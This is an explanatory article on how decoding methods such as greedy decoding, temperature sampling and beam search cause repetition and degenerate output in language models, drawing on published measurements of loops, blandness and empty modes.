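# Why greedy decoding produces repetition, and what that means for deterministic deployment of language models

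## How a language model chooses its next token

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates how likely each possible next piece, or token, is to follow. To write a sentence, software runs the model, selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The rule for selecting the token is called the decoding method. It is separate from the model, so the same model can produce dull, lively or broken text depending on which rule the operator sets. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. It uses no random numbers, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants the same input to give the same output, but the text it produces is known to tend to repeat itself.

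### Tokens, logits and temperature

A token is a piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run.

The context is the text so far, including the user's prompt. The model computes a vector, a list of numbers, that summarises the context. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector of the same length, and these token vectors stay fixed after training. To score a token, the model multiplies the context vector and the token's vector entry by entry and adds up the products (some models then add a constant for each token). The result is the token's logit, or raw score. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a customer-service agent's context is "refund order please",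 and the context vector is (1.0, 0.5). The token for looking up the order has the vector (2.0, 1.0), so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The token for denying the request has the vector (−1.0, 0.0), so its logit is −1.0.

Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

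Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the operator sets. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. At $T = 1$, the probabilities are those the model learned in training.

The effect of temperature is easiest to see in the ratio between two tokens, because the long sum cancels:

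$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \exp\left(\frac{z_i - z_j}{T}\right)$$

Only the gap between two logits matters, and halving the temperature squares the ratio. Take a vocabulary of just three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
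| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

A temperature of 2, by contrast, flattens the three probabilities to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The ranking of the tokens never changes, and at any temperature above zero every token has a nonzero chance of being chosen.

At a temperature of exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software that accepts this setting usually skips the formula and takes the token with the highest logit, which is greedy decoding. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the two methods differ when two tokens tie for first place. As the temperature falls toward zero, the formula splits the probability evenly between them, whereas greedy software breaks the tie by a fixed convention, typically by taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. Exact ties rarely matter in practice, but near-ties do, because greedy decoding always picks the top token, whether it leads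 by a millionth of a logit or by ten logits.

### The probability of a whole text

A model that scores one token at a time also gives a probability to any complete text, by multiplication from left to right:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. If the first token has probability 0.6 and the second has probability 0.4 given the first, the pair has probability 0.24. The vocabulary also includes an end-of-text token for stopping, which has its own logit and contributes a factor like any other token.

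Developers train the model by showing it a very large body of human writing and adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, so that the tokens people actually wrote get higher probability. This produces a probability distribution over next tokens but does not determine which token to write. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against the common phrase "predict the next best word" because the model does not supply a best word, and selecting one is a separate decision with its own aims.

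The probability of a whole text shrinks quickly as the text gets longer, so researchers usually report perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a pick among ten equally likely options. The two-token text above has a probability of 0.24, so its perplexity is about 2.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), the paper that made the repetition problem widely known, measured perplexity on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model of that year. The model continued the openings of web documents, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. The greedy text had a perplexity of 1.50 under the model, compared with 12.38 for human-written text, which means the greedy text was far more predictable to the model.

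### Greedy decoding and plain sampling

In symbols, greedy decoding sets

$$x_i = \arg\max_v P(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

which reads: of all tokens $v$, take the one with the highest probability given the text so far. Temperature makes no difference to it, since dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves the largest one the largest.

Plain sampling draws the token at random in proportion to the same probabilities. One way to program this is to lay the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, give each a stretch as long as its probability, generate a random number between 0 and 1, and take the token whose stretch contains it. With the table's three tokens at temperature 1, the first token's stretch runs from 0 to 0.665, the second's from 0.665 to 0.910, and the third's from 0.910 to 1. A random number of 0.7 therefore selects the second token. At temperature 0.5, the first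 token's stretch extends to 0.867, so the same number selects the first token.

In practice, the random numbers come from an ordinary algorithm that starts from a number called the seed and produces a sequence that only looks random. A sampler given the same seed and the same probabilities will select the same tokens again. Hydari and Iqbal add that nothing before the draw is random by design. Training randomly switches off parts of some networks, but standard software disables this when the model is in use. Fixed weights and a fixed context should therefore give fixed logits, though on real hardware they may not always do so.

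Sampling can be done by adding random noise to greedy decoding. On graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, software often divides each logit by the temperature, adds separate random noise to each result and picks the token with the largest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this picks each token with exactly its softmax probability, as Aboulalaâ shows.

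Unlike greedy decoding, plain sampling draws whole texts from the model's distribution over texts, because it draws each token in turn and a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. A text with probability 0.24 will come up in about 24 runs out of 100. Sampling without adjustments is therefore the right way to find out what a model has learned. It works less well for writing usable text, because tens of thousands of very unlikely tokens together hold enough probability that one is drawn now and then, and the model must then continue from it. Lowering the temperature makes this rarer, and other methods exclude the unlikely tokens altogether.

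### Why greedy decoding can miss the most probable text

Greedy decoding does not always find the text that the model rates as most probable, because it chooses each token without considering the ones that could follow. Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. The most probable next token has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, although the best text beginning with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

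The 0.6 for A is the combined probability of all the texts that begin with A. There may be many of them, each fairly improbable, while nearly all of B's probability goes to a single text. Hugging Face's *How to generate text* (2020), a widely used tutorial from the company behind a popular open-source library for running language models, gives an example with real words. After "The", greedy decoding picks "nice" and ends with "The nice woman", which has probability 0.20, even though "The dog has" has probability 0.36.

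A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁹⁴ different texts of twenty tokens, too many to search exhaustively for the most probable one. Holtzman and colleagues note that exact search is intractable for models of this kind and that beam search is usually used instead.

Beam search keeps the $b$ most probable partial texts at each step, where $b$ is the beam width. Greedy decoding is beam search with a width of 1. At each step, the search extends every text it has kept by every token in the vocabulary and computes the probability of each result to select the next $b$. With a width of 2 in the example above, it keeps both A (0.6) and B (0.4) after the first step. After the second step, the best extension of B has probability 0.36 and the best extension of A has probability 0.24, so beam search returns the text that greedy decoding missed.

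Long texts need a correction, since every further token multiplies in another factor below one. Ten tokens at probability 0.5 each come to about 0.001 and five tokens at 0.4 each come to about 0.01, so an uncorrected search prefers the shorter text even though each of its tokens is less probable. The usual remedy, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives in its account of decoding, is to divide the logarithm of the text's probability by a power of its length:

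$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n^{\alpha}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the score ranks texts by perplexity, and the ten-token text wins.

Beam search is an approximation that finds more probable text than greedy decoding on average, but it sometimes returns the same text or a less probable one. The Hugging Face tutorial's claim that it will always find a more probable text is therefore too strong. For example, if the first token can be A, with probability 0.51, or B, with probability 0.49, greedy decoding chooses A. If A's best continuation has probability 0.4, the greedy text has a probability of 0.204 after two tokens. If B has two continuations at 0.5 each, both of those texts have a probability of 0.245, so a beam of width 2 keeps them and drops the greedy text. If the greedy text then continues with a token at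 0.9 while no token after the other two exceeds 0.3, greedy decoding finishes at about 0.18 and beam search at no more than about 0.07.

Beam search suits tasks where the input largely fixes the output, such as translation. Aboulalaâ reports that developers had largely abandoned it for conversation and creative writing by 2026. It still helps in understanding repetition, because it tests whether greedy decoding writes badly because it chooses each token without looking ahead. If that were the only cause, looking further ahead should help. Hugging Face gave GPT-2 the opening "I enjoy walking with my cute dog". Under greedy decoding, the model wrote "I'm not sure if I'll ever be able to walk with my dog" twice. With five beams, it still wrote the sentence twice, with "him" in place of "my dog". This is only one prompt, but the failure to look ahead does not seem to be the main cause.

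### Why operators choose greedy decoding anyway

Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service agent chooses among four candidate tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking a question and denying the request. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, respectively. Under plain sampling, the agent would handle identical requests differently from run to run and would refuse about one customer in fifty. Greedy decoding would look up the order every time, because that token has the highest probability.

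The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) follows this reasoning in recommending greedy decoding and beam search where consistent outcomes are critical, such as in drafting formal documents. In early 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, advised users of its programming interface to set the temperature close to 0 for analytical tasks, but warned that results would not be fully deterministic even at 0.

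Since then, several large providers have removed the temperature setting from newer models. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Google ignores the parameter from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards, plans to return an error for it in future models, and tells developers who want more determinism to write explicit rules into the model's instructions. A user in the *GPT-5 models* thread on OpenAI's developer forum quotes an error message indicating that the smaller GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding is now mostly an option for organisations that run a model on their own machines or use a service that still exposes the setting.

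Of the nine decoding methods for which Holtzman and colleagues list results, greedy decoding repeated itself the most. Operators who can choose their decoding method and pick it for repeatability therefore get the one most prone to repetition. Whether repeatability has to come with repetition depends on what causes the repetition, and on whether greedy decoding really produces the same output every time.

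## What degeneration is and how it is measured

Degeneration is repetitive, bland or empty output from a model that predicts human text well. This definition doesn't specify whether the model or the decoding method is at fault, but the same model can fail quite differently under another method. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With beam search of width 32, the model kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. With plain sampling, it did not loop but wrote nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They count such incoherence as degeneration too. It comes from very unlikely tokens that plain sampling sometimes draws. Greedy decoding and beam search mostly avoid those tokens but fail in other ways.

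### Loops, blandness and empty output

Loops are the easiest fault to recognise. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages using greedy decoding. In one continuation, the model lists languages and then repeats "Portuguese" until the text ends. In another, it repeats the sentence "We're going to crash". In a basketball player's biography, it reports one team selection after another, changing little but the date.

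A loop can also repeat an idea without repeating the words. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small reasoning model, which is trained to write out long working before it answers. The model repeatedly generates the claim, in slightly different words, that the letters of a two-letter word are in alphabetical order. It later repeats a single sentence exactly. A program that searches for exact copies would miss much of the earlier, reworded repetition.

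Bland text relies on common words and says little that is specific, but it may contain no loop. Welleck and colleagues counted 10,800 distinct tokens in their model's greedy continuations and 19,800 in the human continuations of the same passages. Holtzman and colleagues measured how much each passage overlapped with the other passages produced by the same method. On their scale, where higher means more alike, greedy text scored 0.50 and human text 0.31.

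Output can also stop too early or never start. For the unicorn story, beam search with a width of 64 or more made both GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL stop immediately after the prompt. An empty answer contains no repetition, so it would score perfectly if we measured degeneration by counting loops.

### Repetition that good text needs

In the human-written Wikipedia articles that Welleck and colleagues used, 49% of words had already appeared among the preceding 128. The model's top prediction was a repeat 62% of the time, even though it was predicting from the human text and had no repetitive output of its own to continue. In about 35% of all positions, its top prediction was both a repeat and wrong.

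Much of the repetition in human text is necessary. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of names of people and cities, set phrases and proverbs. Songs repeat refrains, programs reuse variable names, and contracts keep to their defined terms because a synonym might suggest a different meaning. Sometimes the user wants repetition for its own sake. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to write the letter "a" 100 times.

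The target should therefore be the human rate of repetition, not zero, as Xu and colleagues argue. Software that forbids a model to reuse any phrase will prevent loops but also remove repetition that belongs in the text.

### The GPT-2 experiment

Holtzman and colleagues counted a passage as stuck in a loop if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated at least three times. They applied this test to the GPT-2 Large passages whose perplexity they had measured. The table gives some of their results. Top-k sampling with k = 40 draws only from the 40 most probable tokens.

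| Source of the text | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 1 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |

A perplexity of 1.50 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.67, compared with about 0.08 for human text. People regularly choose words to which the model assigns low probability, whereas greedy decoding does so only when every option is unlikely. A low loop rate does not guarantee good text. Plain sampling loops about as rarely as people do, but its perplexity is nearly twice theirs, which is consistent with the nonsense in the unicorn story.

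Beam search appears to do much better than greedy decoding on this measure. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this largely to wider beams producing shorter passages, which may end before any phrase has appeared three times. The number of distinct three-token sequences stayed very low at every beam width, so wider beams did not produce more varied text.

Welleck and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every continuation the same length, 100 tokens. They also replaced the yes-or-no test for a loop with the share of duplicate n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens:

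$$\text{repetition} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

For runs of four, beam search with a width of 10 was more repetitive than greedy decoding, averaging 52.3% compared with 44.2%. The average in human text was 0.6%. The model, beam width and metric all differ from Holtzman's, so length may not explain the whole reversal, but whether greedy decoding ranks as the worst method clearly depends on how one counts repetition.

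### Whole sentences and whole collections

Xu and colleagues looked for sentences identical to the one immediately before. These are very rare in human writing, at about 0.02% in Wikitext-103, the collection of Wikipedia articles that Welleck and colleagues also used. Greedy decoding from a model about the size of GPT-2 Large produced them often, and was more likely to repeat whole sentences than single words or short phrases. In one continuation, the model wrote that a lunar crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands and repeated this until the text ended.

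Another measure of repetition is the rate of duplicate sentences anywhere in a 100-token continuation, which was 14.5% for greedy decoding and 0.01% for human writing. In the same greedy text, the rate of duplicate four-word runs was 44.2%. The sentence rate is probably lower partly because 100 tokens hold only a few sentences, so there is little room for a long sentence to repeat.

None of these counts measures whether the text is good. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu et al., 2023) describes a broader measure, which compares a collection of machine text with a collection of human text. The score is between 0 and 1. It falls if the model writes things that people would not, such as loops, or if it fails to write kinds of text that people do, as when its range is narrow and bland. In Xu's experiments, the same model scored 0.34 with greedy decoding and 0.94 with top-k sampling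 (k = 50).

The two kinds of measure can rank models differently. Xu and colleagues tested two versions of a training method meant to discourage repetition. Under greedy decoding, the stronger version repeated itself less, with 7.6% of four-word runs duplicated against 28.3% for the milder one, but it also had a lower MAUVE score, 0.48 against 0.57. Its text usually had little to do with the passage it was supposed to continue.

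### Open-ended and directed generation

In these experiments the model received a short opening and could continue it in almost any direction, so researchers call the task open-ended generation. In directed generation, such as translation, summarisation or question answering, the input largely determines what the output should say. After a model translates one sentence of a document, it has a new source sentence to translate, and a copy of its previous output would no longer fit. Holtzman and colleagues accordingly describe repetition and blandness as smaller problems in directed tasks, where beam search was the usual method.

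Directed tasks can also be affected. Holtzman and colleagues cite reports of similar problems in translation when the search used very wide beams or found the most probable output exactly. Summarisation models are commonly prevented from using any three-word sequence twice, and Xu and colleagues followed this practice when they tested one. Clean summaries from such systems are therefore weak evidence that the model itself would not repeat.

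Xu and colleagues reduce repetition by training the model to make each further copy of a sentence less probable than the last, by a fixed factor. A factor of 0.5 worked best for open-ended text, and a milder 0.9 worked best for summaries. They conjecture from this that repetition is worse where the model has more freedom.

In deployment, the task therefore matters as much as the decoding method. Extracting a date from a contract is a directed task with a short answer, so greedy decoding has little opportunity to loop. Holtzman and colleagues place goal-oriented dialogue somewhere between directed and open-ended generation. Reasoning models are harder to classify, because a mathematics problem may have a single correct answer but the model can take many routes to it over thousands of tokens of working.

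### Looping after GPT-2

Looping became less severe as models grew and as developers improved the data for instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Ginart and colleagues report that by 2025 the leading chat models largely no longer needed a repetition penalty (a setting that lowers the scores of tokens already used), even under greedy decoding. Some smaller instruction-tuned models still looped.

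Repetition became a problem again with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues found that some instruction-tuned models in the Qwen and Phi-4 families barely looped on competition mathematics, while reasoning models from the same families looped heavily at temperature zero. *Jais 3* (November 2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a separate training stage against "doom loops", in which a model repeats a span of text until it reaches its output limit. All six models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, went through this stage. A looping response never reaches an answer, and when a model is acting as an agent, one such response can stall the entire task.

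### Why loop rates from different studies do not compare

Researchers now use a wide range of definitions, and many of their results appear simply as a percentage for repetition or looping.

| Study | What counts as repetition | Percentage of what | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtzman and colleagues | A phrase of 2 or more tokens, 3 or more times at the end | Passages | Up to 200 tokens |
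| Welleck and colleagues | A run of 4 words seen earlier in the continuation | Runs of 4 words | 100 tokens |
| Xu and colleagues | A sentence identical to the one before | Sentences after the first | 200 tokens |
| Ginart and colleagues | Any string 20 or more times, with a second check by GPT-4o | Responses | Up to 24,000 tokens |
| Pipis and colleagues | The same 30-gram 20 or more times, anywhere | Responses | Up to 30,000 tokens |

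Suppose a model writes a sentence of ten different words ten times and then stops. Holtzman's test finds a loop. Welleck's measure gives 90%, because the passage has 97 runs of four words and only ten different ones. Xu's gives 100%, since every sentence after the first is a copy. Pipis's test finds no loop, because the model would have to write the sentence 22 times for any run of 30 words to occur 20 times. The basketball biography scores 28% on Welleck's measure, although no sentence in it exactly copies the one before.

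The strict threshold suits long reasoning, where harmless repeats accumulate. Pipis and colleagues rescored their temperature-zero responses with a looser rule, any 10-gram occurring 10 times. The measured looping rate for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, rose from 4% to 49%. When they read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, nearly all were false alarms, such as a model reusing an algebraic expression it needed. The choice of rule can also change which model appears to loop more. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a higher rate than OpenThinker3-1.5B under the strict rule (49% to 30%) but a lower one under the looser rule (74% to 84%).

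Reported loop rates also vary with settings and prompts. In *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME, a US mathematics contest, and found loops in under 7% of its answers. Pipis and colleagues had found 49% on questions from the same contest. But Duan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a repetition penalty, and they looked for repeated sentences or for repeating digits that ran past 500 tokens. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) reports that, under the same default settings, Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of its outputs when asked for prose and 16% when asked for structured output. A rate measured on essays may therefore underestimate looping in a system that fills in forms.

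Whether the model ever finishes may also matter more than whether it loops. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) records both tight loops and natural endings, where the model stops by itself before the token limit. On one prompt, a repetition penalty increased the number of runs with tight loops from two in eight to seven in eight for a 26-billion-parameter model, but the model also reached a natural ending substantially more often. Whether the penalty counts as an improvement therefore depends on which outcome is measured.

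## Why the most probable text is often poor text

Beam search looks further ahead than greedy decoding, but it also loops, and very wide beams made GPT-2 stop before generating any text. Both methods try to find the mode, the single most probable complete text under the model. For many models the mode is poor text, so searching harder for it makes the output worse. Researchers disagree about why the mode is poor.

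### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

The most probable outcome can be unlike anything that normally happens. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Heads is more likely than tails on every flip, so the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, which is about 11 million times lower.

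But the mode, 100 heads, is a single run, and someone who flipped the coin all their life would almost certainly never see it. About 1.4 × 10²⁸ runs have exactly 60 heads, and together they have a probability of about 0.08. Runs with between 50 and 70 heads make up about 97% of what the coin produces.

The runs that do turn up have about the same average surprise. The surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the entropy, $H$, is the surprise to expect on average. For this coin, $H$ is 0.971 bits per flip. The typical set contains every run of length $T$ whose average surprise lies within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the entropy:

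$$\left| -\frac{1}{T}\log_2 p(x_1, \dots, x_T) - H \right| < \varepsilon$$

A run with 60 heads averages 0.971 bits per flip, which matches the coin's entropy. The all-heads run averages 0.737, so it falls outside the typical set if the allowed margin is small. As runs get longer, the typical set comes to hold nearly all of the probability, but it often excludes the most probable run.

A writer who always chose the most predictable word would be like a coin that only ever landed heads. The comparison is loose, because the theorem behind the typical set assumes a process that runs forever with stable statistics, and ordinary language models do not meet that condition, partly because their texts end. But the comparison does show that a model can have every probability exactly right even though its most probable text looks nothing like its usual output.

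### The most probable translation is often empty

Finding a language model's mode exactly is usually too slow, but Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, managed it for translation. They searched for the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences, using the output of beam search as the first translation to beat. A text's probability can only fall as the text gets longer, so the search could drop any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found, along with all its continuations. BLEU, in the last column, measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.

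| Search method | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the end-of-text token on its own. The method that always found the most probable translation therefore returned empty output too often to be useful, while the methods that usually missed it produced good translations.

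An empty translation can be the most probable output because only one token, the end-of-sequence token, lowers its probability. Suppose the best real translation has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. Its total probability is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, so the empty translation is more probable if the model assigns even a 1 in 20,000 chance to stopping immediately. Longer sentences make this worse, and the most probable translation was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens. A larger and more carefully built model did better, but its most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

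When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty translations by requiring at least a quarter of the source sentence's length, exact search tended to return translations not much longer than that minimum. Dividing each translation's score by its length restored normal lengths, but exact search then scored 36.4 BLEU on a subset of the sentences, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

These results explain the "beam search curse" described in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020), in which widening the beam beyond a certain point makes translations worse. A wider beam makes fewer search errors, so its output comes closer to the mode, which is often a poor translation.

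Results from newer systems are mixed. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, translated English into 124 languages with the multilingual model NLLB-200. About half of the languages benefited from a beam width of 7, the widest they tried. *Salute the Classic* (2024) suggests that the problem may not apply to large language models at all. Its translator, built on Llama 2, scored 41.6 BLEU with five beams and 39.2 with sampling at a temperature of 0.1. But five is a normal width for translation, so this comparison is weak evidence about very wide beams.

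In other tests, wider beams still made the output worse. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports that they more often produced text in the wrong language, which significantly lowered BLEU. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), the chat model Command R was asked to answer in a language other than that of the request. For languages outside the Indo-European family, its score for keeping to the requested language fell from 73.9 with greedy decoding to 65.6 with ten beams.

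### The likelihood trap

Results from translation leave open whether probable text is bad only because it is short. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) controlled for length by having GPT-2 Large write continuations of exactly 30 tokens. They chose 100 of these from across the range of probabilities and asked 146 crowdworkers to rate their quality. Ratings rose with the text's log probability up to −58.09 and then fell. They named this the likelihood trap.

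Their examples show that text can be poor when its probability is either too high or too low. One opening describes the start of the Atlanta Falcons' 2015 football season. A continuation with a log-probability of −74 discusses the team sensibly, but one at −14 has a few new words and then repeats the opening. At the other extreme, a continuation of an opening about a company's phone menu, at −229, contains strings of random letters.

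Over 30 tokens, a log-likelihood of −74 corresponds to a perplexity of about 12, close to what Holtzman and colleagues measured for human text, and −14 corresponds to about 1.6, close to their figure for greedy text. The turning point is at a perplexity of about 7, which puts greedy text far inside the trap and human text well outside it. That figure is approximate because each point on the curve averages only five texts, and it would differ for another model or task.

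When Zhang and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 without adjustment, fewer than 0.5% of the samples were more probable than the turning point. Below that point, more probable text was better on average, which is why mild measures such as lowering the temperature can improve a model's writing even though maximising probability ruins it.

### Do people avoid predictable text?

Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to how people communicate. People avoid stating the obvious, because a reader learns nothing from words they could have filled in themselves. Human writing therefore repeatedly departs from the most probable continuation. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) likewise reports that people routinely use words that fit the context precisely but rank low among a model's predictions.

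In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) tested the hypothesis that text seems human when its total surprise is close to the model's average. They generated stories and summaries with several decoding methods and had five annotators rate each text. For each story prompt, they estimated the average surprise from 100 samples. Human-written stories and the best-rated machine stories clustered around that average, while the worst-rated stories tended to be much more predictable. Texts within one standard deviation of the average received significantly higher ratings than texts outside that range.

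The result fits the hypothesis about communication, but it would also fit a simpler one, that any accurate model of varied text could behave this way, whatever the writers' motives. The coin's mode is atypical even though coin flips communicate nothing. The hypothesis about communication also doesn't explain why a mode should be empty. If writers avoid the obvious, we would expect a bland mode, such as "I don't know", which Zhang and colleagues describe as a perfectly reasonable remark that makes for poor conversation when a chatbot gives it on every turn.

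### Is the training objective at fault?

Welleck and colleagues argued that the standard training objective, predicting the next token of human text, itself produces models that favour repetition. Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for assigning probability to unwanted tokens.

They found that a model's top prediction repeats a recent word more often than human writers do, but this gap does not show that the model overestimates repetition. Top predictions overrepresent whatever is common, even when every probability is right. For example, a perfect model of the biased coin, which lands heads on 60% of flips, would predict heads on every flip.

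Random samples are a better test of whether the model learned in training that people often write in loops, because samples reflect all of its probabilities and not only the largest. In Holtzman's experiment, most of GPT-2 Large's greedy passages looped, but its plain samples looped about as rarely as human passages. If the model had learned this, its samples should have looped more often.

Training also matters. The high perplexity of GPT-2's plain samples shows that the model has not learned the distribution perfectly, and in Stahlberg and Byrne's translation experiments, the most probable output was empty for half as many sentences with the larger model as with the smaller one. A different objective can also change what greedy decoding produces, as unlikelihood training does, but the improvement does not prove that the original objective caused the fault.

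### The mode as the wrong target

Eikema and Aziz argue that researchers had been blaming models for a fault in the decoding method. They trained translation models between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, then compared human translations with random samples from the models and with the output of beam search. The samples matched the human translations fairly well in length, vocabulary and word order. The beam search output matched them less closely and was usually shorter.

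They also measured how widely the models spread probability across translations. For each sentence, they drew 1,000 samples and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. On the standard German test sentences, these translations covered 6.9% to 9.1% of the total probability on average. For Sinhala and Nepali, they covered less than 1%. The empty translation was also rare. Depending on the language pair, it appeared in the samples for 2.8% to 33.3% of test sentences, and when it did, it appeared about 1.2 times per 1,000 samples on average.

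A text that comes up once in 1,000 tries is weak evidence of what a model has learned, even if it is the most common one. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode of such a flat distribution is essentially arbitrary. They prefer minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws many samples and chooses the one most similar to the others.

The case against the mode is strong, but searching for probable text is not always a mistake. Beam search produced better translations on average than a single random sample, scoring 28.6 against 22.4 on METEOR, which measures similarity to a human translation. A flat distribution also doesn't fully explain why the mode is bad. If a model spread its probability over thousands of good translations, the mode would be an arbitrary choice among them and would still be good.

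### A little noise in the data

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, fill this gap with an argument about errors in the training data. Suppose an input has $N$ good outputs, all equally probable. Noise in the data replaces the output with probability $\varepsilon$, and the replacement is always one of the same 10 bad outputs, again with equal probability. A model that learns this distribution perfectly gives each good output a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad output a probability of $\varepsilon/10$. A bad output becomes the mode when

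$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \varepsilon > \frac{10}{N+10}$$

A short, simple sentence might have 20 good translations. The threshold is then 10/30, so the most probable translation is good as long as noise affects less than a third of the data. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable abstracts, which lowers the threshold to about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were noise, each of the 10 bad abstracts would be more probable than any good one, but sampling from the same model would produce a bad abstract only once in a trillion tries on average.

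Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors. They are rare as a group, but there are so few distinct ones that each is more probable than any single good text. Examples are an empty answer and a copy of the input, each of which can be produced in only one way. In an experiment the paper cites, Ott and colleagues added training pairs whose "translation" was a copy of the source, which made the resulting models fail more often under search.

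Other kinds of noise have the opposite effect. If a model is trained on 100-word stories in which each word has a 1 in 10 chance of being misspelled, a sampled story contains ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 contains none. (The paper gives this chance as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.) The mode has no mistakes, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any particular misspelling. Whether sampling or choosing the mode is safer therefore depends on the kind of error in the data.

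If this account is right, the mode should be empty more often when there are more good answers, even if the model assigns an empty answer no more probability. Yoshida and colleagues found this pattern in a Chinese–English translation model. As source sentences got longer, the probability of an empty translation fell, but the mode was empty more often, because the probability of each good translation fell faster.

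They also found the exact modes of LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and of Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions that other developers had trained further to follow instructions. In a test of 1,000 instructions, the mode was empty for 70.7% with LLaMA-7B, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. LLaMA's non-empty modes mostly answered factual questions with a single right answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the instructions with empty modes were generally more open-ended.

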